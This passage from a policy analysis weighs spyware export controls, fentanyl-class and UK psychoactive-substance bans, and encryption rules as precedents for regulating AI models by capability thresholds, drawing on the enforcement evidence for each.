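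After the exemptions, the United States adopted the control through a rule that was published in October 2021, took effect in March 2022 and let companies make many exports without a licence. The department that issued it had earlier dropped a broad version of the control, which is fairly good evidence that narrowing a control can persuade a country to adopt it. But the rule came four years after the exemptions, and concern about commercial spyware grew in that time, so the narrower text was probably necessary but not the only reason for the adoption.

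The control has also grown in one place, the EU. Since 2021 exporters there have needed a licence for surveillance tools that are not on the EU's list if they know that a customer intends to use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The EU added this rule about use without changing the definition of intrusion software.

There is little public evidence about enforcement, and most of it concerns individual companies. In November 2021 the American government put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on its trade blacklist by name instead of defining what NSO sold. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. These cases show that governments can pursue large commercial sellers, but they are too few to show whether the 2017 exemptions let any dangerous tools through.

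### Synthetic drugs

Of the three, drug laws vary most in how they define what they ban. Some list single substances, some cover chemical families, and some cover nearly everything that has a psychoactive effect.

**Listing one drug at a time** makes clear which drugs are restricted and requires evidence about each one. Before the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently list a substance administratively, the health department must evaluate it against eight factors, including its potential for abuse. Meanwhile, a chemist can change part of the molecule and sell a drug that isn't on the list. The European Union's drugs agency recorded 50 new psychoactive substances in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026).

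A 1986 law already let American prosecutors bring cases over unlisted drugs that were "substantially similar" to a listed drug in structure and effect, but they had to prove the similarity each time. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that this took a lot of time, and that different juries reached different conclusions about technical evidence.

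**Chemical families.** In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a class of "fentanyl-related substances", except in approved research. Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. The class covers any substance whose structure differs from fentanyl's by one or more of five kinds of change, unless another listing already controls it. It includes thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has made.

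As with a compute threshold, officials can apply this definition without knowing how dangerous a particular item is. It also produces similar errors. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the class may include inactive substances and leave out dangerous opioids with a different structure. A 2019 bill would have defined the drugs by how they act on the body's opioid receptors, which is closer to a capability threshold. But that definition too would have covered a useful drug, morphine.

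GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the best figures on what the class ban did. Law enforcement reports of fentanyl-like drugs not listed by name fell 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. Most of that drop is probably due to a change in which drugs were counted. Shortly before the class ban, the DEA had listed 11 of these drugs by name, which removed them from the later count, but police still encountered them 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. If the earlier figure includes those 11 drugs, as it seems to, the comparable total fell 17 per cent, from 7,058 to 5,852. GAO did not try to establish the cause of the decline.

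Prosecutors rarely used the class ban in its first years, bringing only eight cases by December 2020. DEA officials say the ban worked by removing the incentive to invent new fentanyl variants, which would also explain the small number of cases. But the number of sentences for trafficking in fentanyl itself rose from 895 in the 2019 fiscal year to 3,639 in 2024. If dealers stopped inventing variants, many may have sold the original drug instead, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation.

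The class ban also slowed research. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the substances, and the median federal review of a complete application took about two months. But with state and university approvals, the whole process for a drug in this category could take more than a year. Some of that research would be needed to show that a banned substance is harmless or useful. The health department had been unable to evaluate the whole class, partly because officials could not identify every substance in it.

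The ban was supposed to last two years, but Congress extended it ten times and made it permanent in July 2025. Several bills had offered a faster way to remove harmless substances, but the final law did not include one. The expiry date forced Congress to reconsider the ban repeatedly, though Congress never ended it. The category didn't widen in those seven years.

China adopted its own class ban in May 2019. American officials, including the president, had urged China to act and called it a top priority, so this is unusually clear evidence of one government influencing another. American officials consider China's definition slightly broader than their own because it includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. American border seizures of fentanyl and similar drugs from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to 10 in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Seizures from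 Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period. GAO could not say how much the Chinese law contributed to these changes, and seizures from China had begun falling before it took effect.

A ban on one family of drugs also leaves the next family legal. Reuters reports that nitazenes, potent opioids with a different structure from fentanyl, were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. In October 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration (2025) listed seven nitazenes individually, while an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have banned them as a class. China had earlier listed ten, and EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* warned that this might push producers towards new variants or other opioids. It also noted that another family, the orphines, had appeared.

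The United Kingdom passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 so that it would no longer have to ban new drugs as they appeared. Ireland had passed a similar ban in 2010, and a British expert panel had recommended considering Ireland's approach. The British act bans the production, supply and import of any substance that people take for its psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines. It doesn't ban possession, except in prison.

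The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that the Act's definition held up in court against sellers of nitrous oxide, who argued that the gas was an exempt medicine or wasn't psychoactive. But a prosecutor still needs a laboratory to match the seized substance to a reference sample, and someone has to test a new substance to show that it affects the brain. Although the definition was broad and based on effects, it left the police with much of the testing that an AI regulator would have to do under a capability threshold.

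The review gives these figures for enforcement, which have no equivalent from before the act because the offences were new:

| Measure | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers that stopped selling the drugs | 332 | First six months |
| Arrests | 492 | First six months |
| Seizures | 989 | To March 2017 |
| Prosecutions | About 270 | By the review of November 2018 |

Open sales largely ended, and drug use fell among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office concludes that most of the act's main aims appear to have been achieved, though it could not compare Britain with a similar country that had no ban. Some shops had closed before the act took effect. Scotland and Northern Ireland had already ended all or nearly all retail sales, and Northern Ireland had used ordinary consumer protection law to do it.

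Street dealers took over much of the trade, use remained high among homeless people and prisoners, and new drugs kept appearing. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, interprets the same review as an admission of extensive failure. The disagreement is mostly about which aim mattered. The act worked well against shops but poorly against the cycle it was meant to end, in which new drugs replaced banned ones.

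Even after its nearly general ban, Britain continued to list drugs by name or family, because its older drug law has heavier penalties and bans possession. It added 29 drugs to that law in June 2017 alone. The Home Office suggests that these penalties and the laws of other countries may still give chemists a reason to invent new drugs.

### How well each case transfers to AI

How much AI regulators can learn from each case depends on how easily people can copy the restricted item, how many producers make it, how quickly it changes and how officials can detect it.

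| Item | Ease of copying | Producers | Speed of change | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models | Hard while the weights stay secret | A few companies | New models every few months | Questions to the company, and tests with its cooperation |
| Open-weight models | Easy, though running a large one needs costly hardware | More companies, in several countries | Similar, with many modified versions | Public releases, but private use is hard to see |
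| Encryption | Very easy | Many companies and individuals | Slow | Key length is easy to check, but online copying is not |
| Hacking software | Easy until someone fixes the flaw it uses | A few large sellers, many researchers and criminals | Fast | Difficult, since sellers and buyers keep it secret |
| Synthetic drugs | The recipe is easy to copy, but each dose must be made | Many, mostly hidden | About one new drug a week in Europe | Laboratory tests on samples |

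Of the three cases, **hacking software** is the most useful comparison, at least for restrictions on models with cyberattack abilities. Those restrictions would apply to some of the same people, and regulators would have the same difficulty separating attack from defence. The market for government spyware, like the AI industry, has a few large sellers that officials can identify. The main difference is that the developer of a closed model can switch it off and see how customers use it, which an exporter of spyware often can't.

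**Encryption** ranks second. It is the best precedent for a numerical threshold that became outdated as computers improved, and for an export rule that became hard to justify once foreigners had the same product. It is a poor precedent for closed models, because users can't copy them as they could copy encryption software. For open-weight models it should rank first, since a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The comparison is still imperfect because any home computer could run the encryption program PGP, but few can run the largest open models.

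**Synthetic drugs** are the least relevant of the three cases. Most producers break the law and hide from the police, while frontier developers have known offices, staff and data centres. Anthropic complied with the June letter the same evening. A regulator should therefore expect much less outright evasion from frontier developers than from drug makers. The British shops are a closer comparison because they were visible businesses with something to lose. Most stopped selling without formal enforcement, while street dealers carried on. A restriction on AI models might likewise work well against large companies and badly against anonymous people who modify open models. The drug case would become more relevant if dangerous abilities became cheap enough for many small groups to produce.
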